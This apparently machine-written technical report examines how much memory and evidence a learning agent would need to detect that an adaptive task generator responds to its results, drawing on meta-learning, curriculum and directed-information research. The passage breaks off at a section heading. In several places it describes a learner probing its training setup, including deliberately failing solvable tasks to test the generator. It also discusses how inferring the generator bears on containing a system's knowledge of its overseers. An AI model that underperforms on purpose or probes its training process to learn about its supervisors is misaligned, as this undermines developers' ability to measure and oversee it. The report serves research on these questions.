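# Memory and context requirements for a learner to track an adaptive task generator

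## Learners, task generators and what it means for a generator to adapt

A task generator is the program, model or person that decides which task a learning system gets next. Many developers of AI agents use generators that adapt to the learner's measured performance, sending easier tasks after repeated failures and harder ones after repeated successes. The learner usually receives only the tasks and isn't told that a generator exists or how it chooses them. The learner's design and training determine whether it could still work out that its results affect its tasks. It would need a record of several tasks and its results on them, some variation in its behaviour, an incentive during training to use that record, and enough time for the pattern to show.

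### Weights, working memory and meta-learning

Most of these learners train by reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The agent sees the track, chooses direction, speed and braking, and earns a reward of one at the finish line and zero everywhere else. Because later rewards count for less, the agent does better by driving fast. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network's trained parameters, called weights, determine which action follows from each input, and they change only during training updates.

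A memoryless policy picks actions from the current observation alone. That is enough when the observation shows everything that matters, but a single frame of a racing game may not show how slippery the road is. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that in such cases an agent often has to combine information from its whole history of actions and observations, typically with a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size internal state from step to step. Other agents keep a window of past steps and look back over it. The internal state and the window are both forms of working memory, which fills as the agent acts, without a training update, and which the training program can clear at any point. The agent's memory span is the stretch of experience between two resets, or the length of the window if that is shorter.

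Working memory makes a second kind of learning possible. An in-context meta-learner is an agent trained on many tasks so that it can improve at a new one by using the experience in its memory, while its weights stay the same. Two papers from November 2016 established this approach in reinforcement learning. In one of them, *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network the usual observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag marking the end of each run. The network kept its internal state over several runs at the same task and lost it when the task changed. Training maximised the total reward over those runs, so it favoured early exploration that improved later runs. In a maze, for instance, the best plan is to search for the target on the first run and walk straight to it on the next.

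Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested the same idea on two-armed bandits, problems in which the agent pulls one of two levers with unknown odds of giving a reward. They trained each network on 20,000 such problems of 100 pulls each, froze its weights and gave it 300 new ones. The best network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, because the network could no longer use the results of earlier pulls to choose later ones.

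In both papers, each new task came from a fixed distribution regardless of how the learner did on the last one, and the learner started each task with an empty memory. The learner's results therefore had no effect on later tasks, and if they had, the learner would have had no record from which to detect it.

Papers in this literature define "episode" and "trial" differently. Duan and colleagues call one run an "episode" and the series of runs at one task a "trial". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), which introduced DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, reverses the two terms, with a footnote noting the change. Wang and colleagues also use "episode" for the whole series, but their "trial" is a single pull of a lever. A statement that memory "resets every episode" can therefore mean that it resets after each run or only after the whole series. From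 here on, this report uses *attempt* for one run at a task from reset to end, and *task block* for all consecutive attempts at one task.

### Three sources of tasks

Suppose a learner has to solve mazes, which get harder as the number of walls increases. A fixed random sampler draws the number of walls from the same distribution every time, which researchers call domain randomisation. A scheduled generator might start with five walls and add one after every thousand mazes, regardless of how many the learner has solved. An adaptive generator might add a wall after each maze the learner solves and remove one after each failure. In all three cases, the resulting sequence of tasks is the curriculum.

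Let *hₙ* be the record of what the learner did and scored on its first *n* tasks. The random sampler draws the next task from a distribution *p*(*T*), the scheduled generator from *p*(*T* | *n*), and the adaptive generator from *p*(*T* | *n*, *hₙ*), which must vary with *hₙ*. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using a function Λ, the environment policy, that maps the learner's policy π to a distribution over environments. Under domain randomisation, Λ(π) is the uniform distribution for every π, whereas under an adversarial generator it changes with π.

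A learner that improves steadily will get steadily harder mazes from both the schedule and the adaptive generator, and with suitable numbers the two lists could be identical. The two differ in which maze they would have given next if the learner had done worse. A single smooth run of successes is therefore almost no evidence of which generator is at work, and a statistical test for a response needs variation in the learner's behaviour.

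Some generators combine a schedule with adaptation to the learner. Dennis and colleagues describe one by Campero and colleagues, in which a trained teacher proposes places for the learner to reach. The teacher's reward depends on whether the learner needs more or fewer steps than a threshold, which rises linearly over training. The generator as a whole is adaptive because the teacher's proposals depend on the learner.

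### How adaptive generators choose

In the simplest method, filtering, the generator collects candidate tasks, lets the learner try each one and discards those that are too easy or too hard. In *CPMobius* (2026), a language model called the Coach writes reasoning problems for a second model, the Player, and keeps those that the Player answers correctly between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The Coach is also trained, with a reward that multiplies the Player's score on the problems by the Player's gain in accuracy on a separate validation set, so the Coach gets no reward for a batch that doesn't improve the Player. The Adaptive Agent's training also used a filter, together with the replay method described next.

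Replay methods store useful tasks and reuse them. The usual measure of usefulness is regret, the gap between the best return any policy could get on a task and the return the learner gets now. If the best possible return on a maze is 0.9 and the learner averages 0.3, its regret is 0.6. Regret is close to zero on a maze the learner has mastered, and zero on a maze that no policy can solve, since the best policy fails there too. High regret therefore identifies tasks that are possible but not yet learned. Generators usually can't compute the best policy, so they estimate regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes one estimate that replaces the unknown optimum with the highest return the learner has reached on the task so far.

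Prioritised level replay uses such a score to choose tasks. The generator picks a task from its store of high-scoring tasks with probability *p*. Otherwise it samples a new task at random and scores it as a candidate for the store. When the learner replays a task, the generator updates the score, and a task that the learner has mastered loses its priority. A later variant, robust replay, trains the learner only on tasks from the store and uses new ones just for scoring. ACCEL, another variant, also makes small edits to stored tasks, such as moving an object, and scores the results. In Jiang's original version, the score was the average error in the learner's predictions of its future reward, a quantity computed from inside the network. A generator can therefore respond to something the learner never observes.

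Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended replay so that the generator varies the instruction and the environment together. In their tests, most random pairings of the two were impossible to solve, such as an instruction to open a red door in a room without doors. Learners trained on random pairings solved almost nothing, while those trained with regret-based replay did far better. Results like this explain why developers use adaptive generators.

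A third method trains an adversary to build the tasks. If the adversary simply earns reward when the learner fails, it has an easy way to win, which is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues solved this with a second learner. Their system, PAIRED, has a protagonist, which is the learner they want to train, an antagonist, which tries the same tasks, and an adversary that sets the layout of each environment. Both learners make several attempts at each environment, and the estimated regret is

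regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this number and the protagonist trains to lower it. An impossible maze scores zero, because both learners fail. Once the protagonist can solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones that the antagonist can still solve. Jiang found a weakness of PAIRED in a car-racing environment, where it tended to exploit incidental differences between the two learners and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. A protagonist would find it difficult to make sense of such tasks, because they depend partly on the antagonist's score.

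*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) returns to the plain contest, in which a teacher network earns reward when the student fails. The teacher chooses from a list of tasks instead of building new ones, which limits the damage it can do, and an added term in its objective keeps it from concentrating on too few of them. Its choices move towards tasks the student fails and away from tasks the student has mastered. In the paper's main formula, each choice depends on the student's history. In the training loop as printed, however, it depends only on the teacher's parameters, which change after each round. A teacher that uses the history can react to a particular failure at once, while one that adapts only through its parameters changes its task probabilities gradually.

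In the newest systems, a language model writes the tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a proposer writes a problem, a solver tries it several times, a program checks the answers, and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate *s*. A frequent choice of reward is 1 − *s*, given only if the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once, which favours problems the solver solves only rarely. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the proposer's choice of difficulty with 1 − |2*s* − 1|, which peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, and is 0.5 when it succeeds a quarter of the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Smaller bonuses go to tasks with distinct intermediate steps and to varied exploration. The proposer acts in the environment before setting a task, so every task it sets is one it has just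 carried out. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone-style apps, a solver trained this way completed 59.67 per cent of tasks, against 62.65 per cent for one trained on tasks written by people.

In Explorer-Zero, the proposer and solver take turns training, and each is frozen while the other learns. The solver sees the task description and the interface to the environment, but none of the proposer's work. The solver's past successes still shape its next tasks through the proposer's weights. CompassPlay's own method relies on a signal even further from what a solver could observe. It rewards the proposer for tasks whose effect on the solver's weights, estimated from gradients, points in the same direction as the effect of training on a set of reference problems.

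### Why a learner's view of its generator matters

Some researchers would like to build capable systems that know very little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gives reasons for caution about advanced AI designs that rely on models of human values, preferences or other aspects of human thought and behaviour. A system that has learned little about people is further from being able to manipulate them, but keeping it that way rules out some forms of human oversight, because a system under close supervision has reason to learn about its supervisors. A designer who accepts this limit on oversight might train a system on mathematics or physics alone and remove every mention of people, and of the system itself, from its data. The order of the tasks could still reveal some of what the designer tried to remove. If problems reliably get harder after successes and easier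 after failures, then something outside the problems takes the system's results as input. A learner that found this regularity would have evidence that its results go somewhere and affect what it gets next, even if no single problem mentioned either fact.

### Change, response and purpose

People can easily overstate what such a learner would have found out, because they often confuse three claims. The first is that the learner notices that its recent tasks differ from its earlier ones. The second is that it notices that its tasks depend on what it did. The third is that it attributes this dependence to an agent with purposes, such as a teacher who wants it to improve or an opponent who wants it to fail.

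None of these guarantees the next. A schedule changes the tasks without responding to the learner, and a learner could follow it perfectly by counting tasks. Prioritised replay does respond, but its mechanism is a list of scores and a rule for sampling from it. Jiang writes that curriculum learning always involves the concept of a student and a teacher, and treats the replay rule as one of the teachers in a game. This framing let him prove things about the algorithm, but a learner could predict the rule's behaviour exactly without any concept of a teacher.

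Tasks can also be designed with a purpose without adapting to the learner. A textbook author has aims and a reader in mind, but chapter six is the same whether or not the reader understood chapter five. A language model trained on human writing might well infer correctly from the wording of its exercises that they have an author, but that would not tell it whether the exercises depend on what it does.

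A generator can adapt without being designed to respond to the learner or trained to steer it. In one of CompassPlay's comparison runs, a single network both wrote coding problems and solved them, but it was trained only on solving and received no reward for writing suitable problems. Its problems could still change during training, because each update based on its results also changed the weights it used to write the next batch. The network was therefore an adaptive generator by the definition above.

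A learner tracks an adaptive generator if it uses its own past results to predict upcoming tasks better than it could from the sequence of tasks alone, or if it takes the effect of its results on later tasks into account when choosing what to do. It does not need any view about who or what is generating the tasks.

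## What evidence would show that the generator responds

A learner's results can help it predict its next task only if they carry information that the earlier tasks don't. Let *T₁, …, Tₙ* be the tasks so far and, as before, let *hₙ* be the record of what the learner did and scored on them. The generator responds to the learner at this point if

I(*hₙ* ; *Tₙ₊₁* | *T₁, …, Tₙ*) > 0.

The left side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the record *hₙ* reduces uncertainty about the next task for an observer who already knows all the tasks so far. It is positive if the next task still depends on what the learner did, and zero otherwise.

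The sum of these terms over a whole run is the directed information from the learner's behaviour to its tasks. Massey introduced this quantity in 1990 to analyse communication channels with feedback. In *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality*, Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015) interpret a value of zero to mean that one sequence has no causal influence on the other.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses directed information to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment, which is how much its actions influence its observations. An agent and its environment both turn a history into a next output, so the definitions apply to either, and the paper proves that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If the generator is the environment, how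 much it responds to the learner equals how much the learner influences the tasks it receives. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) uses the same definition for a single agent in a single environment.

Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity is zero for any system whose outputs depend only on the length of the history or on its own past outputs. A schedule that adds a wall after every thousand mazes is an example of the first kind, and a generator that picks mazes at random without repeats is an example of the second. Both have zero plasticity even though their tasks change.

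### An improving learner on a hardening schedule

Rising difficulty can look like a response when the learner improves at the same time. Suppose a schedule sends 200 tasks, each followed by one that is either harder or easier. During the first hundred, the next task is harder 20 per cent of the time, and during the second hundred, 80 per cent of the time. The schedule takes no account of results. Meanwhile the learner improves from 20 per cent success to 80 per cent. On average, its record would look like this:

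| Tasks | Successes | Harder task after a success | Harder task after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 101–200 | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Within each half, success makes no difference to the next task. Over the whole record, however, harder tasks follow successes more than twice as often as they follow failures. A chi-squared test of independence on the bottom row gives 25.9, well above the 6.6 threshold for significance at the 1 per cent level. The association is real, but it arises because success and difficulty both increased with time.

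The formal definition avoids this mistake by comparing different possible runs at the same position *n*. A learner has only one run and sees each position once, so it has to assume that the generator's rule stays the same over some stretch of tasks, or allow explicitly for a schedule that drifts. A researcher outside the system has better options, such as yoked controls, which give a second learner the task sequence recorded for the first.

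Hidden features of the tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose a designer writes a list of mazes in advance, some mazes have slippery floors that the learner can't see, and slippery mazes usually come just before harder ones. A failure then suggests a slippery floor, which predicts a harder maze. The learner's record therefore improves its predictions, even though the list takes no account of the learner. Abel and colleagues condition on the past to remove confounders, but this works only for confounders that show up in past observations. A learner could avoid the problem by deliberately failing some tasks, chosen at random. These choices are unrelated to the floors, so if the next tasks depend on the choices, the generator must be responding to the learner.

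### How many tasks it takes

One example is a generator that sends a harder task with probability 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, and an easier task otherwise. The learner succeeds half the time, whatever the difficulty. Half the tasks are harder than the one before, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The best explanation that assumes the generator ignores the learner's results is therefore that it picks harder or easier tasks with equal probability.

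An observer can compare the two explanations by how probable each makes the next task. If the task follows the responsive pattern (harder after a success or easier after a failure), the responsive explanation gave it a probability of 0.7 and the coin gave it 0.5. The odds in favour of response then go up by a factor of 1.4. If the task goes against the pattern, they are multiplied by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With a responsive generator, the first case happens 70 per cent of the time, so the average gain in the logarithm of the odds is

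0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082 per task.

The unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, so an observer who starts with even odds needs about 4.605/0.0823 ≈ 56 tasks. The same calculation for other generators and success rates gives the following:

| Chance of a harder task after success / failure | Learner's success rate | Nats per task | Tasks for odds of 100 to 1 |
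|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 50% | 0.368 | 13 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 50% | 0.082 | 56 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 50% | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 90% | 0.030 | 153 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 100% | 0 | No number suffices |

Weaker responses take many more tasks to detect. The gap between the two probabilities is 0.4 for the 0.7/0.3 generator and 0.1 for the 0.55/0.45 one, and detecting a gap a quarter the size takes about sixteen times as many tasks.

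Frequent success also slows detection. If the learner succeeds 90 per cent of the time, harder tasks come up 66 per cent of the time overall, so the best non-responsive explanation is a biased coin that gives a harder task with probability 0.66. After a success, a responsive generator gives a harder task with probability 0.7, which is hard to tell apart from 0.66. After a failure, the probability drops to 0.3, which is much easier to tell apart, but the learner fails only one task in ten. Those failures provide almost nine tenths of the evidence. A learner that always succeeds never sees what follows a failure, so a coin with probability 0.7 explains its tasks as well as a responsive generator does.

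All these figures also depend on the learner having its own results in its record. If it remembers the tasks but not how it did on them, and it succeeds half the time, the 0.7/0.3 generator looks like a fair coin and the evidence per task falls to zero. Partial knowledge of the results helps less than one might expect. If the generator responds to a score that the learner can't see, and the learner's own impression of success or failure agrees with that score 75 per cent of the time, the probabilities from the learner's side become 0.6 and 0.4, and the number of tasks needed rises from 56 to about 229.

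The learner's behaviour must also vary in ways that the tasks don't already determine. Suppose the maze generator adds a wall after each success and removes one after each failure, and the learner solves every maze with up to ten walls and none with more. The learner soon alternates between solving ten-wall mazes and failing eleven-wall ones. A fixed alternating schedule would explain these observations equally well, because the number of walls already determines each result. Abel and colleagues prove that no agent has measurable plasticity in a deterministic environment. By the symmetry between agent and environment, a generator shows no measurable response to a learner whose behaviour follows deterministically from the history. This learner would have to fail an occasional ten-wall maze, or solve an occasional eleven-wall one, before it could learn anything about the generator from its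 results.

### What the ideal observer already knows

The task counts above assume an ideal observer who already knows both hypotheses, including the exact probabilities, and only has to choose between them. They are also averages. After 56 tasks with the 0.7/0.3 generator, about two thirds of runs would give odds between 5 to 1 and 1,800 to 1. An observer who initially sees only a 1 per cent chance that the generator responds would need about 112 tasks on average to reach odds of 100 to 1.

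A real learner doesn't start with the two hypotheses. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou give a test for an observer who doesn't know the probabilities. The observer estimates the directed information per step from how often short patterns occur, then multiplies it by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. If there is no influence, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with

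*ℓᵏ*(*mᵏ⁺¹* − 1)(*ℓ* − 1)

degrees of freedom. Here *m* is the number of possible results, *ℓ* is the number of possible tasks, and *k* is how many steps back the process may depend on. With two results and two kinds of task, this gives 6 degrees of freedom for *k* = 1, 28 for *k* = 2 and 120 for *k* = 3.

When there is no influence, the average value of the statistic equals the number of degrees of freedom, so an observer who allows for a longer dependence needs more evidence to rule out chance. At the 1 per cent level, the statistic has to exceed 16.8 for *k* = 1 and 48.3 for *k* = 2. With the 0.7/0.3 generator, the average starts at 6 and 28 respectively and rises by about 0.165 per task, so it would reach these thresholds after roughly 66 and 123 tasks. The chi-squared approximation is rough with so few observations, and more possible tasks or results would quickly increase the number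 of tasks needed.

The test also assumes that results and tasks together form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the last *k* steps, by a rule that stays the same over time. A schedule that gets harder over time breaks this assumption, and so does a learner whose weights are still changing. The test could therefore wrongly indicate that the generator responds to the improving learner in the earlier table.

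Knowing the hypotheses doesn't help if both are wrong. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that beliefs about another agent measure only how likely each hypothesis is relative to the others, so settling on one shows only that the alternatives did worse. The same table gives an extreme example. The schedule took no account of the learner, but an observer who compared the 0.7/0.3 generator with a fair coin on those 200 tasks would end up with odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of a response. Neither hypothesis allowed for a schedule that changed halfway through.

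### Ortega and Legg's test for a reactive environment

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, ask how an agent could tell from raw data whether its environment is friendly, hostile or indifferent. They use two-armed bandits that place one reward behind one arm each round. One agent plays 1,000 rounds by tossing a fair coin. Another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. Both use each arm about equally often, and an indifferent bandit gives them the same reward. Friendly and hostile bandits use information about the agent's strategy to place the reward. By the paper's formula, the coin-tosser receives about 0.5 per round from all of them, while the predictable agent receives about 0.72 from the friendly bandit and 0.13 from the most hostile one.

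To detect this kind of reaction, Ortega and Legg propose estimating

I(π ; *z* | *x*).

Here π stands for the parameters of the agent's private strategy, which set the probabilities of its actions. The action it takes is *x*, and *z* is the environment's action, such as where the bandit puts the reward. If the environment can't react to the strategy, π gives no information about *z* beyond what *x* gives, and the quantity is zero. If the quantity is positive, the environment must have information about the strategy beyond the action itself, which they describe as being able to "spy" on the agent's private policy.

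The test requires the strategy to vary, and the tester has to know which strategy produced each action. The paper's model describes a single round, so learning from many rounds requires further assumptions. The paper mentions one, stationarity, which here means that the way the environment reacts stays the same. The proposal takes up one paragraph of the paper's discussion, and the experiments don't test it.

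The result of applying the test to a task generator depends on what counts as *x*. If *x* is the latest result and *z* is the next task, the test gives zero for the 0.7/0.3 generator, because that generator uses only the latest result. The test would therefore class it as non-reactive, even though it responds to the learner. A generator that uses the learner's success rate over its last twenty tasks could give a positive value, because the strategy also affected the nineteen earlier results. If *x* is the complete record of tasks and results, only a generator that uses information from outside the record can give a positive value. Jiang's original replay method would be a candidate, since it scored tasks by prediction errors inside the learner's network. Ortega and Legg's measure is therefore useful for detecting a generator that uses information from inside the learner. To detect one that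 responds to visible results, the learner should test whether *hₙ* helps to predict the next task, as in the definition at the start of this section.

They also suggest inferring the strength and direction of the reaction. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015), in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, describe a bandit's "attitude" with a single number that ranges from cooperative through indifferent to fully adversarial, and show how a player can learn the best strategy from its draws and rewards. An environment counts as friendly if it raises the agent's reward and hostile if it lowers that reward. A generator that sends harder tasks after successes might therefore look hostile, even if its designer built it to help the learner improve.

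### Testing a hypothesis about another agent

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a way to test a hypothesis about another agent without an alternative hypothesis. The hypothesis is a program that takes the history of interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action. The tester uses these probabilities to generate an artificial sequence of actions, then scores how well the real and artificial sequences fit the hypothesis. Further artificial sequences show how large a difference in scores to expect by chance, and the tester rejects the hypothesis if the real difference has a p-value below 0.01. A learner could test a generator the same way by treating each task as one of the generator's actions.

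The first experiments tried the test on agents that acted at random, with probabilities that changed from step to step but didn't depend on the tester. Each of the 1,000 interactions lasted 10,000 steps. The tester's hypothesis was correct in half of them and was a different random behaviour in the other half. Accuracy, the share of steps at which the test was right, was often close to 100 per cent and remained high as the number of available actions rose from 2 to 20. The test was as accurate with 50 artificial sequences as with 100, and still averaged 90 per cent with 10.

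One of their three scoring rules worked very poorly on its own. It compared how often the other agent used each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it would. In the long run, all the random agents used their actions about equally often, so the rule failed to detect most of the wrong hypotheses. A learner that counted only harder and easier tasks would have the same problem with the 0.7/0.3 generator, whose totals match those of a fair coin.

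The second set of experiments is closer to a learner with an adaptive generator, because the other agents adapted to what the tester did. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 10 interactions of 10,000 steps in each of 78 two-player games with two actions per player. The other agents were decision trees, neural networks or a mixed type that could lead, follow or punish. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed, whichever scoring rules it used.

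They attribute this to the method, in which the tester doesn't actively probe the other agent. In a decision tree, each branch depends on the tester's past actions. If the hypothesis is wrong only about branches that those actions never reach, more data won't reveal the error. Similarly, a learner that always succeeds can't test its hypothesis about what the generator does after a failure. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had the tester act at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It remained relatively low for neural networks. Random actions may not explore the networks well enough, and some pairs of networks had almost identical action probabilities, so telling them apart would take much more evidence.

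### Probing on purpose

A tester can learn more by choosing actions for what they will reveal than by acting at random. In *Detecting contingencies*, Butko and Movellan (2010) studied this using an earlier experiment with ten-month-old infants. A robot answered the sounds of some infants, while others got a recording of its answers to a matched infant. Infants with the responsive robot made five times as many sounds. Some of them made a sound and then waited quietly for several seconds, as if for an answer.

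Butko and Movellan worked out the best strategy for a simple robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker to find out whether someone is answering it. The robot should make a sound, then stay silent for as long as a person normally takes to reply. It should make another sound only when it is much less certain about the noise level in that reply period than about the background noise. In a 43-second simulation with a responsive partner, the robot made six sounds about 5.9 seconds apart. One infant in the original experiment made seven, about 5.8 seconds apart. The simulated robot started with a 1 per cent probability that someone was responding and ended nearly certain of it.

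A robot that always chose the action that gave it the most information immediately would never make a sound, because its own voice briefly drowns out everything else. It would keep learning a little about the background noise without ever finding out whether anyone answers. Planning a few seconds ahead is enough to avoid this. In a setting where people usually replied within 2.4 seconds, a version with 6.5 seconds of memory that planned 3.5 seconds ahead achieved more than 99.5 per cent of the best strategy's performance.

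Butko and Movellan rewarded their robot for reducing its uncertainty about whether someone was there. A learner trained only to solve tasks, by contrast, must give up reward to probe its generator, because its most informative action is often to fail a task it could have solved.

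## What memoryless, recurrent and attention-based learners can retain

An observer needs about 56 tasks to detect the 0.7/0.3 generator, and a learner can use that evidence only if it still retains some trace of those tasks. A designer can check this by listing everything in the learner that past experience can change and what clears each item.

| Item | What it can hold | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
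| Current observation | Whatever the environment shows, plus the last action and reward if the designer supplies them | The next step |
| Recurrent state | A fixed-size summary of earlier steps | A reset, which may come after each attempt, after each task block or never |
| Attention window | A separate record of each recent step | Newer steps, which push out the oldest, or a reset |
| Stored notes | Text or summaries that the agent or its software writes | Overwriting or deletion |

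The weights are a separate store.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete list of this kind for its own agent. The agent keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and a short summary of everything earlier. When the buffer is full, the network combines its contents with the old summary to write a new one, then empties the buffer. The summary, the buffer and two counters take up 249,868 bytes. The agent keeps all of this between attempts but loses it when a new task begins, so its memory span is one task block.

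An estimate of what a learner remembers can be too low if it leaves out some of the places where the learner stores information. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, trained policies to imitate a robot that sees two cues, one for where to grasp an object and one for where to place it, and then waits before using either. A policy has to retain two bits during the wait. A simplified readout of one recurrent network's state recovered only 1.06 bits because it missed the parts of the state that held the rest. A policy can also store a cue in the position of its own arm. A learner that has a body or can move objects may therefore keep a record outside its network that survives a network reset.

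### Memoryless policies

A memoryless policy starts each new task with no record of whether it solved the last one. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that can't account for the current task's dynamics and rewards learns an average policy, which is generally not the best for any particular task. Similarly, a memoryless policy trained with both responsive and non-responsive generators would learn a single compromise for all of them.

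Giving the policy its last result helps only slightly. In the 0.7/0.3 example, a policy that receives both its last result and whether the new task is harder can update its odds once. It starts again from even odds at the next task, so its odds never exceed 1.4 to 1 (a probability of 58 per cent).

In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested a memoryless agent on the Endless T-Maze, a task that needs memory. The agent sees a left or right cue at the start of each corridor and has to turn that way at the end, where the next corridor begins with a new cue. With corridors of length ten, the agent succeeded in 50 per cent of runs with one corridor, 16 per cent with three and 4 per cent with five. Guessing would give 50, 12.5 and 3 per cent.

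The exception is when the current observation reveals the past. When Li, Xu and colleagues let information about the placement cue leak into a policy's observations, the policy's success rate rose from 59 to 96 per cent. A visible score, counter or difficulty level could do the same for a learner with an adaptive generator. Suppose the generator starts with five walls, adds one after each success and removes one after each failure, and the screen shows the learner's total successes and failures. After 14 successes and 6 failures, the maze has 13 walls (5 + 14 − 6). A schedule that adds a wall every two mazes would have reached 15. A memoryless policy could distinguish the two from a single frame if training had taught it to compare the wall count with the totals.

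With a less predictable generator, it matters a great deal which totals the screen shows. Suppose it shows the number of successes and the current difficulty under the 0.7/0.3 generator. Over a long run, these have a correlation of 0.4, which gives an average of

−½ ln(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.087 nats

in favour of response. That is about as much as the learner would get from a single task if it knew the result just before it, and it stays the same however many tasks the totals cover. The totals have lost the information about which result came before which task. A display that showed how often harder tasks had followed successes, and how often they had followed failures, would preserve all the evidence.

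### Recurrent agents

A recurrent agent could keep these counts itself if its memory span is long enough and its capacity is large enough. The resets determine its memory span, which is how long it can retain the counts. Its capacity is how much information its state can hold at once.

A few bytes of state could be enough for the learner in the 0.7/0.3 example. It has to count how often a harder task and an easier task followed a success, and how often each followed a failure. After 56 tasks, each of these four counts is between 0 and 56, so it takes log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 bits, and all four take 23.3 bits. The learner also has to remember its latest result and the last task's difficulty until the next task arrives. If the training program clears the state after every task, the learner loses this information however large the state is.

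Real networks have far more memory than the four counts need. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that all the common designs could store about one real number from their input history per hidden unit, and argued that this capacity isn't what limits performance in practice. The smallest memory that Wang, Xue and colleagues tested, in a GRU (one of the two most common types of recurrent network), was 3.1 kilobytes, about a thousand times what the four counts need.

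It is harder to be sure that a network will learn to count. The other common type, the LSTM, updates each unit of its memory by the rule

*cₜ* = *fₜ* *cₜ₋₁* + *iₜ* *c̃ₜ*,

where the network chooses *f* and *i* between 0 and 1 and the new value *c̃* between −1 and 1. If all three are 1, the unit goes up by exactly one, and it can keep going up. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of the old and new values, with weights that sum to one, so its units always stay between −1 and 1.

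Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, with *n* up to 100. The LSTM worked well up to *n* = 256. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once *n* passed 38, even though it had trained on longer strings. A learner tracking an adaptive generator could tolerate such errors, since miscounting one task would change its odds only slightly.

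CountRecall is a test close to the four-count problem. The agent sees 104 cards from four categories, one at a time, and at every step has to say how many cards of a given category have appeared. On questions that depended on cards from earlier 32-step segments, Wang, Xue and colleagues' GRU was right 93.7 per cent of the time, against 99.8 per cent for a network that kept every card. However, these agents earned reward for counting correctly, while a learner earns reward for counting its generator's responses only if the counts help it do better at its tasks.

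Li, Xu and colleagues found that a policy can retain almost no information about something that doesn't affect its task. In one task, the policy could identify which of up to 512 hidden masses an object had, but the mass never affected the expert's choice of action. The policy's memory had room for four bits, and it kept at most 0.04 bits about the mass. Their training method penalised stored information, so policies trained with other methods might retain more. Useful information was also difficult to keep. On a standard memory test, none of their 32 runs learned to hold two or three bits reliably over a delay of 100 steps.

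A recurrent state can also lose information without a reset. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and simple video games, keeping each agent's state from one attempt to the next. Once an agent had worked out a task, its state settled into a repeating loop and soon returned to that loop after a small disturbance. This makes the agent's behaviour more reliable, but a past result that changed the state only slightly would fade in the same way. The training did not reward counting, and training that did might produce a state that preserves small differences.

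Another problem arises when a state runs for longer than it did in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this in language models, including state-space models such as Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network whose simple state updates let it process long sequences efficiently. In principle, such models can read text of any length, but they often do much worse on text longer than their training sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute this to states that the model never reached in training. Starting some training sequences from the final state of a different sequence largely solved the problem. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) could handle 128,000. If a learner's state was empty at the start of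 every task in training, leaving it uncleared later may therefore not be enough.

### Attention-based agents

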